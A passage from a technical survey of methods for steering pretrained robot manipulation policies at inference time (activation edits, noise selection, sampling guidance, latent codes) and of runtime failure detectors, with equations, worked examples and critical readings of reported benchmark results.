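| MetaWorld | π0.5 | flow matching | 26 | 57% | 81% |
| MetaWorld | π0-FAST | frequency tokens | 27 | 57% | 70% |
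| LIBERO-Long | π0.5 | flow matching | 10 | 43% | 76% |
| LIBERO-Long | π0-FAST | frequency tokens | 9 | 62% | 84% |
| RoboCasa | π0.5 | flow matching | 7 | 40% | 55% |
| RoboCasa | GR00T N1.5 | diffusion / flow matching | 7 | 59% | 75% |
| RoboCasa | Diffusion Policy | diffusion | 7 | 32% | 45% |

The method helped both output types. On LIBERO-Long, it removed about 58% of the failures in both π0.5 and π0-FAST. On MetaWorld, it removed 56% of π0.5's failures but only 30% of π0-FAST's. π0-FAST's use of tokens may not explain that gap, because the researchers edited its last layer but a middle layer of π0.5's action expert, and the two sets of tasks differ. GR00T and π0-FAST share no benchmark, so their results can't be compared.

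The size of the gains is uncertain. Miao and colleagues write that they chose settings on 15 rollouts per task and tested on 30 new ones. But in the captions of some result tables, they describe each rate as the best over all the settings they tried. Every steered π0.5 result on LIBERO-Long is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests 15 test rollouts rather than 30. Picking the best of many settings on so few rollouts would inflate the result.

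A control with random directions adds to this doubt. Over all 26 MetaWorld tasks, a random gate lowered π0.5's success by 3 points, so the gate's directions matter. But on the ten tasks that the paper lists individually, average success rose from 36% to 61% with the random gate and to 79% with COAST. More than half of COAST's gain on those tasks may therefore have come from disturbing the policy or from choosing the best setting.

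The LIBERO and MetaWorld policies were deliberately undertrained because a fully trained policy fails too rarely to provide examples of failure. On a real arm, COAST raised π0.5's success rate by an average of about 40 percentage points over three tasks, with 15 trials each. Steering the token policy was not tested on hardware.

Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, reimplemented COAST on fully trained policies and found almost no benefit. π0.5 rose from 5.3% to 6.5% on 62 difficult LIBERO tasks and stayed at 26.4% on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks. π0 fell from 48.3% to 44.4% on LIBERO-PRO. The researchers used one layer and one aperture for each policy rather than tuning them for each task, and the difficult tasks provided few successes to learn from. Even so, an operator shouldn't expect gains like those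 in the table without tuning.

### Learning what moves the gripper

Gökmen and colleagues' own method, Contrastive Direction Steering (CDS), addresses a different kind of failure, in which a policy can pick up objects but reaches for the wrong one. A person or another model provides a target position, and CDS pushes the policy's movement toward it.

A direction $b_k$ contains one vector for each time step in the action chunk. CDS adds a weighted sum of these directions to the action expert's input tokens at every denoising step:

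$$h_t'=h_t+\sum_{k=1}^{64}\alpha_k b_k .$$

To learn the directions, the researchers run the network with and without each one, using the same observation and the same noisy chunk. The difference in predicted velocity, scaled to length 1, is the direction's effect $u_{k,r}$ in example $r$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{r<s}\exp(u_{k,r}^\top u_{k,s}/T)}{\sum_{j\ne k}\sum_{r,s}\exp(u_{k,r}^\top u_{j,s}/T)},$$

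where $N$ is the number of directions and the constant $T$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The numerator rewards a direction for having the same effect in different scenes, and the denominator penalizes it for duplicating another direction. The policy's weights stay fixed, and nobody has to label the movements. An additional penalty discourages effects unlike the movements in the demonstrations.

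Training does not label the directions, so the researchers calibrate them afterward. They add each direction at strength 1 in 16 new observations and record $m_k$, the average shift in the gripper's end position. In π0.5, 60 of the 64 directions moved the gripper far enough and consistently enough to be usable. Random directions of the same length moved it by a median of 2.8 mm, and none were usable.

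The strengths can come from a lookup method or a gradient method. The lookup method compares the required correction $d$ with every recorded shift $m_k$, picks the direction that matches best, and sets its strength to $\alpha=d^\top m_k/\|m_k\|^2$. Suppose the gripper should end 3 cm farther left and 4 cm farther forward, and the best direction's recorded shift is 1.5 cm left and 1.5 cm forward. Then $\alpha=10.5/4.5=2.33$, the predicted shift is 3.5 cm left and 3.5 cm forward, and the gripper would miss the target by 0.7 cm. The gradient method can combine all 64 directions, and takes two optimization steps through the policy's sampler to bring the predicted end position closer to the target.

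The table shows π0.5's success with the gradient method.

| Test | Episodes | Unsteered | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 difficult LIBERO tasks | 3,100 | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, positions changed | 800 | 26.6% | 45.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, goals changed | 800 | 26.0% | 52.1% |
| LIBERO-PRO, object appearance changed | 800 | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, instruction wording changed | 800 | 96.4% | 84.1% |
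| RoboLab-120 | 720 | 26.4% | 33.1% |

CDS helps when the policy would otherwise go to the wrong place, but it lowers performance by about 12 or 13 points when the policy was already doing well. An operator should therefore leave it off until the robot makes a mistake.

Much of the benefit on the difficult tasks comes from the target information the simulator provided. Moving the gripper straight to the target and then returning control to the policy reached 16.7% on these tasks, not far below CDS. But this simpler method did worse than no steering on RoboLab-120 (17.9%) and on LIBERO-PRO as a whole. When a pointing model supplied the targets from camera images and simulated depth, CDS still reached 17.1% on the difficult tasks.

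On a real Franka arm, CDS scored 79% in 45 trials, compared with 32% in 47 trials for π0.5 alone and 45% in 41 trials for a method that edits the starting noise. Partial successes count as half in these scores. CDS fully succeeded in 67% of its trials, and π0.5 alone in 28%. The researcher who judged the trials knew which method was running, but the difference is large.

Gökmen and colleagues argue that CDS only changes how the policy chooses among its existing movements. They prove that, in an idealized continuous flow, a movement with zero probability before steering still has zero probability afterward. This rules out very little, because a smooth flow that starts from Gaussian noise generally gives every possible chunk some probability. In their check on π0.5, steering changed the probability density of chunks by a median factor of about $e^{1675}$. An operator therefore can't conclude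 from the proof that the steered robot will stay close to what the demonstrators did.

### What repeated denoising does to an edit

A flow policy revises its draft several times, so later steps can undo an earlier edit. Consider one coordinate in a policy that is certain the right action is $a$. At each of $N$ steps, numbered from 0, it moves the draft $x_n$ part of the way there:

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\frac{a-x_n}{N-n}.$$

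At the last step the denominator is 1, so the draft becomes exactly $a$, regardless of the earlier steps. Suppose $a=0.30$, $N=10$, and an edit makes the network aim for 0.40 instead. The output is 0.40 if the edit applies at every step or only at the last one. If it applies only at the first nine steps, the output is 0.30, because the last step removes its effect.

Repeated pushes don't simply add up either. Suppose the edit adds 0.1 to the velocity at each of ten steps but leaves the network's target action unchanged. Each push shifts the action by $0.1/10 = 0.01$, but later steps remove the earlier shifts, so the final action changes by only 0.01 rather than 0.1. In Gökmen and colleagues' two-dimensional test policy, most of the steering's effect likewise appeared in the last quarter of denoising.

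Real policies are less certain than this one. If two routes are still possible, an early edit can push the draft toward one, and later steps will complete that route. The best time to edit may therefore depend on whether the operator wants to choose a route or adjust a movement. Miao and colleagues fitted a separate gate for each denoising step, but this had no consistent advantage. The separate gates raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long from 76% to 80%, left it at 55% on RoboCasa, and lowered GR00T's success rate from 75% to 71%.

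An edit made before a policy chooses a single token works only if it changes which token scores highest. If it does, no later step revises that choice. Small edits can have no effect in either output type, because a flow policy can correct them in later steps and a token policy may still choose the same token.

The location of the edit matters here too, because π0.5's backbone runs once per action chunk and every denoising step uses the same output. The backbone edits by Swann and colleagues and by Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore affect every step without being reapplied, much as a changed instruction would.

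### World action models

A world action model predicts both how the scene will look and what the robot should do, usually with a network designed to generate video. On LIBERO-PRO tasks with changed object positions, CDS raised the success rates of two of these models, FastWAM from 0.6% to 20.9% and Cosmos Policy from 3.2% to 24.2%.

Some world action models may be harder to steer than others. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) compared activations from normal inputs with those from inputs with a shifted camera, a displaced gripper or noisy images. They reduced the activations to three dimensions and tested whether a plane could separate the two groups. The separation was clear in Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT but weak in LingBot-VA, and steering also worked better in the first two models.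 All three build on diffusion transformers, so generating actions by denoising doesn't guarantee a useful direction to steer along.

Where such directions existed, Hong and colleagues used feedback to set the size of the edit, as Buurmeijer and colleagues do, but planned it across many layers. Their controller chooses the edits $u_l$ that minimize

$$\sum_l \big(z_l^\top Q_l z_l+u_l^\top R_l u_l\big),$$

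where $z_l$ is the distance from the target activation at layer $l$, and $Q_l$ and $R_l$ set the cost of missing the target and of making large edits. A linear approximation predicts how an edit in one layer will affect the next. On Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT, this controller made the robot more robust to all three kinds of disturbance than either no steering or a changed prompt.

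## Steering through noise, guidance and latent codes

An operator without access to a policy's activations may still be able to steer it if the policy generates actions from random noise. The operator can choose the noise instead of drawing it at random, or adjust the movement toward a goal at each step as the policy refines it. Some policies also generate the movement from a latent variable or a learned code, which an operator could set.

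These methods work only if changing the input changes the movement in a useful way. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) states the assumption behind much of this work, which is that the policy can already generate suitable actions but does not reliably select them.

### Choosing the noise

In flow matching, the starting noise is the only source of randomness. The same is true of diffusion with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps. The policy is then a deterministic function $a=\pi(o,w)$ of the observation $o$ and the starting noise $w$.

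The simplest way to use this is to draw several noise vectors and keep the best result. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) draws five candidate chunks at a time from a version of π0. A vision-language model produces a visual trace of the task at the start of the episode, and a geometric check compares each candidate with it. If one sample in ten produces the movement the operator wants, at least one of five samples will do so 41% of the time ($1-0.9^5$). Drawing more samples doesn't help if the policy never produces that movement.

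In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) replaced the random draw with a small network that chooses the noise based on the observation. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a reward for success, and kept the policy's weights fixed. Their method, DSRL, only needs to submit noise and read the resulting action, so it could steer a policy available only through an API.

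Many noise vectors lead to nearly the same movement, and trying each one on a robot would waste time. One version of DSRL therefore trains two networks that estimate future reward. The first, $Q^A$, scores actions and learns from what happened on the robot. The second, $Q^W$, scores noise by copying the first:

$$\min_{Q^W}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q^W(o,w)-Q^A(o,\pi(o,w))\big)^2\big].$$

So a noise vector the robot has never tried gets the score of the action it would produce. On a simulated RoboMimic task, this halved the amount of experience DSRL needed.

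The table shows results on real arms, where the researchers used a simpler version without this shortcut.

| Policy and task | Practice episodes | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| small diffusion policy, cube into bowl | about 40 | 2/10 | 9/10 |
| π0, turn on a toaster | 80 | 5/20 | 18/20 |
| π0, put a spoon on a plate | 65 | 15/20 | 19/20 |

In simulation, π0's success rate rose from about 20% to about 100% on a LIBERO task that was missing from its fine-tuning data. All these tests rewarded task success. Rewarding a specific behavior, such as lifting an object low, might teach the network to choose it, but this was not tested. Each new behavior would also need its own practice episodes, whereas a user can insert action tokens into π0-FAST without any.

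For π0, the noise is 32 numbers at each of 50 time steps, or 1,600 in total. Wagenmaker and colleagues made learning easier by choosing only 32 numbers and repeating them at every step. Repeating them may also make the noise a much stronger control than usual. The average of 50 independent draws has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50}\approx0.14$, so a value of 1 repeated 50 times has an average seven standard deviations from zero. The policy almost never received such a consistent offset in training. DSRL may therefore find chunks that π0 would almost never generate from random noise.

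Zhang, Sun and Xiu (2026), in *Beyond Noise Steering*, added a second output to the noise-choosing network. A small mapping turns this output into a vector $f$, which the method adds to the activations $H$ at the action positions:

$$H'=H+\lambda f .$$

The same $f$ goes into several layers at every generation step. This half of the method is activation steering with a direction learned from reward, so it requires access to the policy's internals.

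On RoboMimic's Can task, the combined method reached about 99% success, compared with about 90% for DSRL. Steering the activations alone raised success only from 27% to 52%, so the choice of noise seems to contribute more. With π0 on six LIBERO tasks, the combined method finished episodes 15% to 25% faster than DSRL. Zhang and colleagues describe the main advantage as faster learning, since DSRL nearly caught up on an easier task. They ran all their tests in simulation.

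An operator who knows roughly what the robot should do can also start from a candidate action and find the noise that produces it. *SteerAct* (2026) describes this method, called flow reversal steering. *RoboPrompt* (2026) uses a variant in which a separate module turns sparse human input into a draft movement and the policy refines it. The operator can adjust the balance between the draft and the policy's learned behavior by changing the denoising step at which refinement starts.

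### How much can the noise change?

A one-dimensional case shows what limits this kind of steering. Suppose that for some observation, demonstrators moved the gripper sideways by amounts that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A perfectly trained flow policy turns the noise $\epsilon$ into

$$a=\mu+\sigma\epsilon .$$

If the operator keeps $\epsilon$ between −1.5 and 1.5, the noise can shift the gripper by up to 3 cm either way when $\sigma$ is 2 cm, but by only 1.5 mm when $\sigma$ is 1 mm.

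Noise can select between separate routes only if the policy learned both for nearly the same observation. If 40% of demonstrations go left and 60% go right, a perfect one-dimensional flow sends every $\epsilon$ below −0.25 to the left, because 40% of normal draws fall there. But real policies may not learn both routes. Pan and colleagues' Push-T samples all took the same side, so the noise could only adjust the movement within that route.

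DSRL's large gains are consistent with this. A failed grasp may need a correction of only a few millimeters, and the network can choose new noise for every chunk, so small corrections can add up. Higher task success is therefore weak evidence that noise can make the robot choose a different object or route.

Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options, and that they can't measure this in advance. Their experiments don't show a simple relation between variety and steerability. The policy for the cube task learned from only ten demonstrations, yet DSRL raised its success from 2 to 9 out of 10. On RoboMimic's Can task, tripling the length of training and using a more varied set of demonstrators each made almost no difference to steering.

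DSRL's success rate stayed at 0% on two of ten simulated tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning from fixed datasets, while the best other methods reached 27% and 16%. The policies may have lacked useful alternatives, or the reinforcement learning may have failed to find them.

A more direct test would hold the observation fixed, change the noise and check whether the robot's route changes. *Proprioceptive Sketches as Long-Horizon Intent for Generative Action Policies* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for a policy that also generates a sketch of its route. It varies either the noise or the sketch, which passes in front of or behind a barrier, and measures how the actions change.

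### Guidance during sampling

Guidance adds a push to the denoising process, so it can move an action away from what the policy would have sampled. A diffusion policy's draft at step $k$ is a mixture of a clean action $a$ and noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon .$$

The network estimates $\epsilon$, and the sampler uses this estimate to remove some of the noise. The operator supplies a score $d(x_k)$ that is higher for more desirable movements. Guidance changes the noise estimate to

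$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla_{x_k}d ,$$

where $s$ sets the strength. Removing $\hat\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$ moves the draft toward a higher score. In a flow policy, the equivalent change adds a scaled gradient to the velocity.

Suppose one coordinate of the draft is 0.2 and the operator wants 0.5. With the score $d=-(x_k-0.5)^2$, the gradient is 0.6. Let $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}=0.6$, $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}=0.8$, $s=0.5$ and the network's noise estimate be 0.10. Guidance changes the estimate to $0.10-0.5\times0.8\times0.6=-0.14$. The clean action implied by the draft then rises from $(0.2-0.8\times0.10)/0.6=0.20$ to $(0.2+0.8\times0.14)/0.6=0.52$. Later denoising steps can still revise this value.

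The score can come from a person. *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three forms of human input, each with its own measure of how well a movement matches what the person wants. The method can, for example, guide the gripper toward a point the person supplies. A strong push can make the movement jerky or incoherent, because it takes the draft away from anything in the training data. Of six sampling strategies, the best compromise was to repeat each denoising step several times, which gives the policy more chances to correct the draft after a push.

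Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, let the operator specify an outcome with pictures. They trained a separate dynamics model to predict image features $\hat z$ of the future scene from the current image and a draft action. The score compares this prediction with the features $\phi(g)$ of pictures showing desired outcomes $g^+$ and undesired ones $g^-$:

$$d=\log\sum_i e^{-\|\phi(g_i^+)-\hat z\|^2/\sigma}-\log\sum_j e^{-\|\phi(g_j^-)-\hat z\|^2/\sigma}.$$

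Here $\sigma$ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The gradient passes through the dynamics model to the action, and the policy needs no retraining.

DynaGuide was tested in CALVIN, a simulated desk with drawers, switches and loose cubes. For the fixed parts of the desk, the guided robot performed the chosen behavior in 70% of episodes on average, 8.7 times the unguided rate. Guidance toward a fixed point in space also helped, but less. A policy trained from the start to accept goal pictures did almost perfectly on these parts. But when the pictures showed the right drawer position with the robot and other objects in random places, that policy's success rate fell below 10%, and DynaGuide did 5.4 times as well.

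Du and Song also used the same dynamics model to pick the best of several unguided samples, which tests whether choosing the noise would have been enough. With movable cubes, picking samples did no better than the unguided policy, while guidance still helped. When they removed 99% of the demonstrations of turning on a switch, the guided policy turned it on 40% of the time, again beating sample picking. They explain that near an object, every sample may belong to the same behavior, leaving no sample of a different behavior to pick.

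They then guided an existing policy on a real arm that puts cups on saucers. With two cups at equal distance, the unguided policy chose at random, while the guided robot took the requested color in 72.5% of trials. It found a red cup hidden behind a gray one in 80% of trials. Guidance also doubled how often the robot touched a computer mouse, although the policy had trained only on cups and the robot still touched the mug more often.

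The mouse test suggests that guidance can take a robot beyond what its policy learned. This is useful to an operator, but it means the policy's training can't be relied on to keep the movement reasonable. If the dynamics model is wrong, following its gradient can raise the score without bringing the robot closer to the goal. The score can also penalize collisions, but guidance only makes them less likely.

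Other methods change the score or how strongly it steers the policy. *Steering Diffusion Policies with Value-Guided Denoising* uses the gradient of a value function learned by reinforcement learning. *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy* derives the term that would, in theory, make guided samples follow the desired distribution exactly. It applies this term to real-time control because guidance on whole chunks of actions reacts slowly to a moving obstacle.

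### ACT's latent variable

ACT, a 2023 policy for two-armed robots, uses a latent variable $z$ of 32 numbers to record how demonstrations differ in style, such as in speed.

The training objective of a CVAE starts from the probability of the demonstrated chunk $a$ given the observation $o$, which sums over every possible $z$. An encoder $q(z\mid a,o)$ guesses which $z$ fits the demonstration. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ and moving the logarithm inside the average gives a lower bound:

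$$\log p(a\mid o)=\log\int p(a\mid o,z)\,p(z)\,dz\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(a\mid o,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,o)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction of the chunk. The second penalizes the encoder for moving $z$ away from the prior $p(z)$, a standard normal distribution. In practice, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus $\beta$ times the penalty, and ACT uses $\beta=10$.

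At deployment, the encoder can't supply $z$ because there is no demonstrated chunk to encode. ACT sets $z$ to zero, the mean of the prior. This keeps its behavior consistent, whereas drawing $z$ at random might change the style from one chunk to the next. But fixing $z$ also removes the choice of style, so to the operator ACT works like a regression policy.

An operator could replace the zero with another $z$, for example by encoding a slow demonstration and reusing its $z$ in a new scene. But the network may have learned to ignore $z$, a failure known as posterior collapse. An encoder that reliably distinguishes two equally common styles incurs an average penalty of at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, or 6.9 after multiplying by $\beta=10$.

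Whether encoding the style in $z$ lowers the total loss depends on whether training sums or averages the reconstruction errors. An ACT chunk has 14 joint values at each of 100 time steps, or 1,400 numbers. If training sums the errors, knowing the style needs to reduce each by only 0.005 on average. If training averages them, the average reduction would have to be 6.9, which is impossible for commands scaled to about 1. Averaging would therefore favor a $z$ that carries almost no information.

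There is almost no experimental evidence on whether setting $z$ can steer a CVAE policy. Grant and colleagues tested ACT, their only CVAE, by injecting activations between a cube-transfer task and an insertion task. In ten runs, the injections left every action unchanged to the last bit. A policy that was merely insensitive to them would probably show tiny numerical differences. The injected activations therefore seem never to have reached the computation that produces the actions, so the test provides no evidence about CVAEs.

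In their other ACT experiments, masking the part of the workspace where most of the task takes place lowered success from 100% to 10% on the transfer task and from 78% to 20% on insertion. This shows that ACT depends on the image of that area, but it doesn't test the latent variable. To do that, researchers would have to vary $z$ with the images held fixed.

### Learned action codes

A learned codebook replaces ACT's continuous latent variable with a choice from a finite list. In *VQActFlow*, Zhao, Leggiero and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder that compresses an action chunk into a shorter sequence of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 codebook entries. A decoder turns the sequence of codes back into a movement. Unlike ACT, their policy is trained to generate the codes it uses at deployment.

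It does this with a flow that starts from noise. At every step, the network gives each code $k$ a probability $p_k$, and the draft $x_t$ moves toward the average of the code vectors $e_k$:

$$\mu=\sum_k p_k e_k,\qquad v=\frac{\mu-x_t}{1-t}.$$

At the end, the policy snaps each position to the nearest code. Because the probabilities are available throughout, guidance can change which code the draft approaches. VQActFlow uses the same classifier-free guidance as Yi and colleagues' heads, except that the second prediction omits only the instruction rather than the whole observation. Its guidance weight $w$ equals $1+\lambda$ in their notation, so $w=1$ means no guidance.

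Suppose two codes sit at −1 and 1. The network gives them probabilities of 40% and 60% with the instruction, and 20% and 80% without it. Without guidance, the draft moves toward 0.2. With guidance at $w=4$, the first code's weight becomes $0.4^4/0.2^3=3.2$ and the second's $0.6^4/0.8^3=0.25$. After normalization, the first code has a probability of 93%, and the draft moves toward −0.85.

The clearest evidence that this guidance selects behavior comes from tests on a humanoid robot. In each trial, the robot received an instruction naming which of four objects to put in a box, and each setting had 80 trials.

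| Outcome | No guidance | Guidance ($w=6$) |
|---|---|---|
| success | 23.8% | 57.5% |
| wrong object | 41.3% | 2.5% |
| right object, missed grasp | 35.0% | 40.0% |

Guidance almost eliminated wrong choices but didn't improve the grasp, and too much guidance can make the movement worse. On LIBERO-Goal, success rose from 73.0% without guidance to 81.0% at $w=4$, then fell to 63.0% at $w=8$, where the robot reached the right object but missed the grasp.

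Guidance also works on continuous flow, so the humanoid test doesn't show that the codes are necessary. Zhao and colleagues compared codes and continuous flow on LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 tasks, with matched training. They also trained a critic, a small network that scores whether a code sequence suits the scene and whose gradient is used to adjust the code probabilities.

| Policy | Unguided | Guided ($w=2$) | Guided, with critic |
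|---|---|---|---|
| continuous flow | 76.2% | 78.3% | not tested |
| VQActFlow | 71.8% | 76.6% | 79.3% |

Guidance helped VQActFlow more, but VQActFlow started from a lower rate. Its final lead of one point is about as large as the standard deviation across evaluation seeds, and only VQActFlow had a critic.

The critic's results also show why guidance needs testing in rollouts. Its training data included examples with some codes replaced by wrong ones. A critic trained without these examples ranked successful chunks above failed ones just as well, but using it for guidance lowered success from 76.9% without any critic to 66.4%.

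On a two-armed robot, guidance raised VQActFlow's success rate from 67.0% to 78.5%. Adding the critic raised it to 82.5%, but this second increase wasn't statistically significant. The full method took 350 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 155 without guidance. The continuous flow policy failed on all four tasks because its commands oscillated violently. Other continuous flow policies control robots smoothly, so the failure probably reflects a problem with that policy rather than a general need for codes.

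Zhao and colleagues treat each code as a kind of action. As evidence, they map encoded chunks in two dimensions, where approaching, carrying and manipulating an object form separate groups across tasks. The map shows that the codes reflect the phase of a movement, but an operator would need codes that distinguish alternatives within a phase, such as approaching the left cup or the right one. The researchers didn't test whether swapping codes by hand changes the robot's choice. A single code may not have a fixed effect, because the decoder uses neighboring codes to produce each part of the movement.

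### Why regression has none of these controls

A regression policy computes its action in one pass from the observation alone, so an operator can't steer it by choosing noise, adjusting an intermediate draft or replacing a latent code. With a token policy, an operator can sample several token sequences or guide the token probabilities, but there is no continuous noise vector for DSRL to choose. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether changing the prompt could play a similar role in token policies.

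The operator of a regression policy can still change the instruction, edit activations or correct the finished action. A correction can follow the gradient of the same kind of score that DynaGuide uses. But learned corrections may be less effective than choosing the noise. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' simulated tests on π0, learning a correction to add to the policy's output barely improved success, while DSRL improved it greatly.

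## Detecting failure while the robot is running

Some steering methods help only when the policy is about to fail. Gökmen and colleagues' CDS, for example, lowered π0.5's success on tasks the policy already did well. An operator therefore needs a monitor, a program that scores each moment of a rollout and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### What each head gives a monitor

A token head assigns a probability $p_i$ to each token it picks. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, tested four scores for an action made of $m$ tokens:

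$$\max_i(-\log p_i),\qquad -\frac1m\sum_i\log p_i,\qquad \max_i H_i,\qquad \frac1m\sum_i H_i .$$

The first two scores rise when the policy assigns low probability to the tokens it picks. $H_i$ is the entropy that Chan and Kao measured after inserting tokens, and it rises when the probability is spread over many options. These scores require almost no extra computation because the policy computes the probabilities anyway.

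With a diffusion or flow head, a monitor can draw $K$ action chunks for the same observation. It can then measure their disagreement by their total variance, $\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{cov}(A^1,\dots,A^K)$, or by grouping similar chunks into clusters and taking the entropy of the cluster sizes. Sampling also works with token policies, but the extra samples take time. In Gu and colleagues' tests, drawing ten samples instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.52 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.21.

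A deterministic regression head provides neither signal, but a monitor can still compare the policy's successive predictions or read its hidden activations, which every policy has.

### When two routes are equally good

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle straight ahead, and we record the sideways position the policy would choose, in whole centimeters.

| What the policy would choose | Variance | Entropy |
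|---|---|---|
| always 5 cm left, which is safe | 0 cm² | 0 |
| 5 cm left or 5 cm right, equally often, both safe | 25 cm² | 0.69 |
| any position from 5 cm left to 5 cm right, equally often | 10 cm² | 2.40 |
| always straight ahead, into the obstacle | 0 cm² | 0 |

Variance is higher in the second row, where nothing is wrong, than in the third, where most of the options are bad. Entropy ranks these two cases correctly, but it still rises from 0 to $\ln 2\approx0.69$ for a harmless choice, so a sensitive monitor would raise a false alarm. Neither measure distinguishes the collision in the last row from the safe route in the first.

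*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy for this reason. Its method, FIPER, samples a batch of chunks, sorts the actions at each future step into bins, and adds up the entropies of the steps. It sums this score over a window of recent predictions so that a single moment of choice between actions doesn't trigger an alarm. FIPER raises an alarm only if the camera images are also unfamiliar. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train a network to copy the output of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. The trained network copies that output poorly when an observation is unlike the ones it was trained on.

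On five tasks with small diffusion and flow policies, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 74% for entropy alone and 67% for unfamiliarity alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. This version of FIPER raised an alarm in about 35% of successful rollouts. The researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on these same tasks.

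### Hidden activations against output signals

SAFE reads the last layer's activations just before the policy turns them into tokens or velocities. It condenses them into one vector $e_t$ per prediction, and a small network $g$ adds to a running failure score:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau\le t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ keeps each contribution between 0 and 1. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Gu and colleagues trained both on successful and failed rollouts, labeled only by their outcome, and tested them on tasks left out of training.

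The experiments cover OpenVLA, π0-FAST, π0 and a reproduction of π0, so they include flow matching and two kinds of token, but no regression policy. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on unseen tasks, as a percentage. The AUC is the chance that a failed rollout scores higher than a successful one, so guessing gives 50. Each entry is the score for the best variant of its kind. SimplerEnv is a simulator built to resemble real robot datasets.

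| Policy and test | Output type | Token probabilities | Sample disagreement | Successive chunks | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | binned tokens | 53.8 | 65.4 | no overlap | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | frequency tokens | 69.4 | 80.5 | 85.3 | 84.5 |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | flow matching | none | 75.2 | 69.4 | 73.3 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | flow matching | none | 73.7 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
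| π0-FAST, real arm | frequency tokens | 53.5 | not tested | 38.0 | 64.2 |

SAFE did clearly better than the output signals on OpenVLA and in SimplerEnv. On LIBERO-Long with π0 and π0-FAST, the best output signal did about as well as SAFE. The gaps there are one or two points, much smaller than the variation between different choices of unseen tasks. SAFE's other advantage is that it adds less than a millisecond.

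The results don't support a general ranking of output types. Token probabilities were nearly useless for detecting OpenVLA's failures but gave some warning of π0-FAST's, even though both policies output tokens. How each policy fails may matter more than its output type. In LIBERO, π0-FAST's actions typically became unstable and the arm moved out of view, which is easy to detect. OpenVLA usually froze or shook in one place, perhaps while assigning high probability to very small movements.

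Differences in rollout length can also distort a comparison like this. A LIBERO episode ends when the robot succeeds, so failed episodes always run to the time limit, and a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this by cutting all the episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one. Even so, SAFE flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step, before the robot could have made much of a mistake. It may have recognized tasks or layouts on which the policy usually fails, which is a useful warning but doesn't identify an error in progress.

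On the real arm, no detector scored above 64 on unseen tasks. The 13 tasks on the arm were more varied, and Gu and colleagues suggest that failures on these tasks had less in common.

### Agreement between successive chunks

Many policies predict more steps than they execute, so two successive chunks cover some of the same moments. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure how much the chunks disagree there. If the overlap has $L$ steps and $D$ coordinates, $a'$ is the earlier prediction and $a$ the newer one, the score is

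$$s=\frac{1}{DL}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac1{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big|a'_{i,d}-a_{i,d}\big| .$$

Here $v_d$ is the distance the new prediction covers in coordinate $d$, with a minimum value for when the robot is nearly still. Suppose the earlier chunk predicted gripper positions of 10, 12 and 14 cm, and the new one predicts 10, 9 and 8 cm. The average difference is 3 cm and the new path covers 2 cm, so the score is 1.5. The researchers smooth the score heavily over time because a policy may change its plan once and still succeed.

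This signal needs only the actions, so it can also be computed for a regression policy. But the policy has to predict again before it finishes a chunk, so that consecutive predictions overlap. OpenVLA outputs one step at a time, so its predictions don't overlap. *ActProbe* (2026) uses a similar comparison along with the overall size of the chunk.

A robot that moves steadily toward the wrong object produces consistent chunks, so a consistency check can miss the failure. Seligmann and colleagues therefore add a second detector, which needs no failed rollouts and measures how far the last layer's activations are from those on the training data. In a flow policy, these activations also depend on the random starting noise, so the detector always uses the same noise vector at the first refinement step.

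The comparison includes two flow-matching policies on real robots. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means every failure ranks above every success.

| Task | Entropy, X-VLA | Entropy, π0.5 | Chunk agreement, X-VLA | Chunk agreement, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Drawer | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Cups | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

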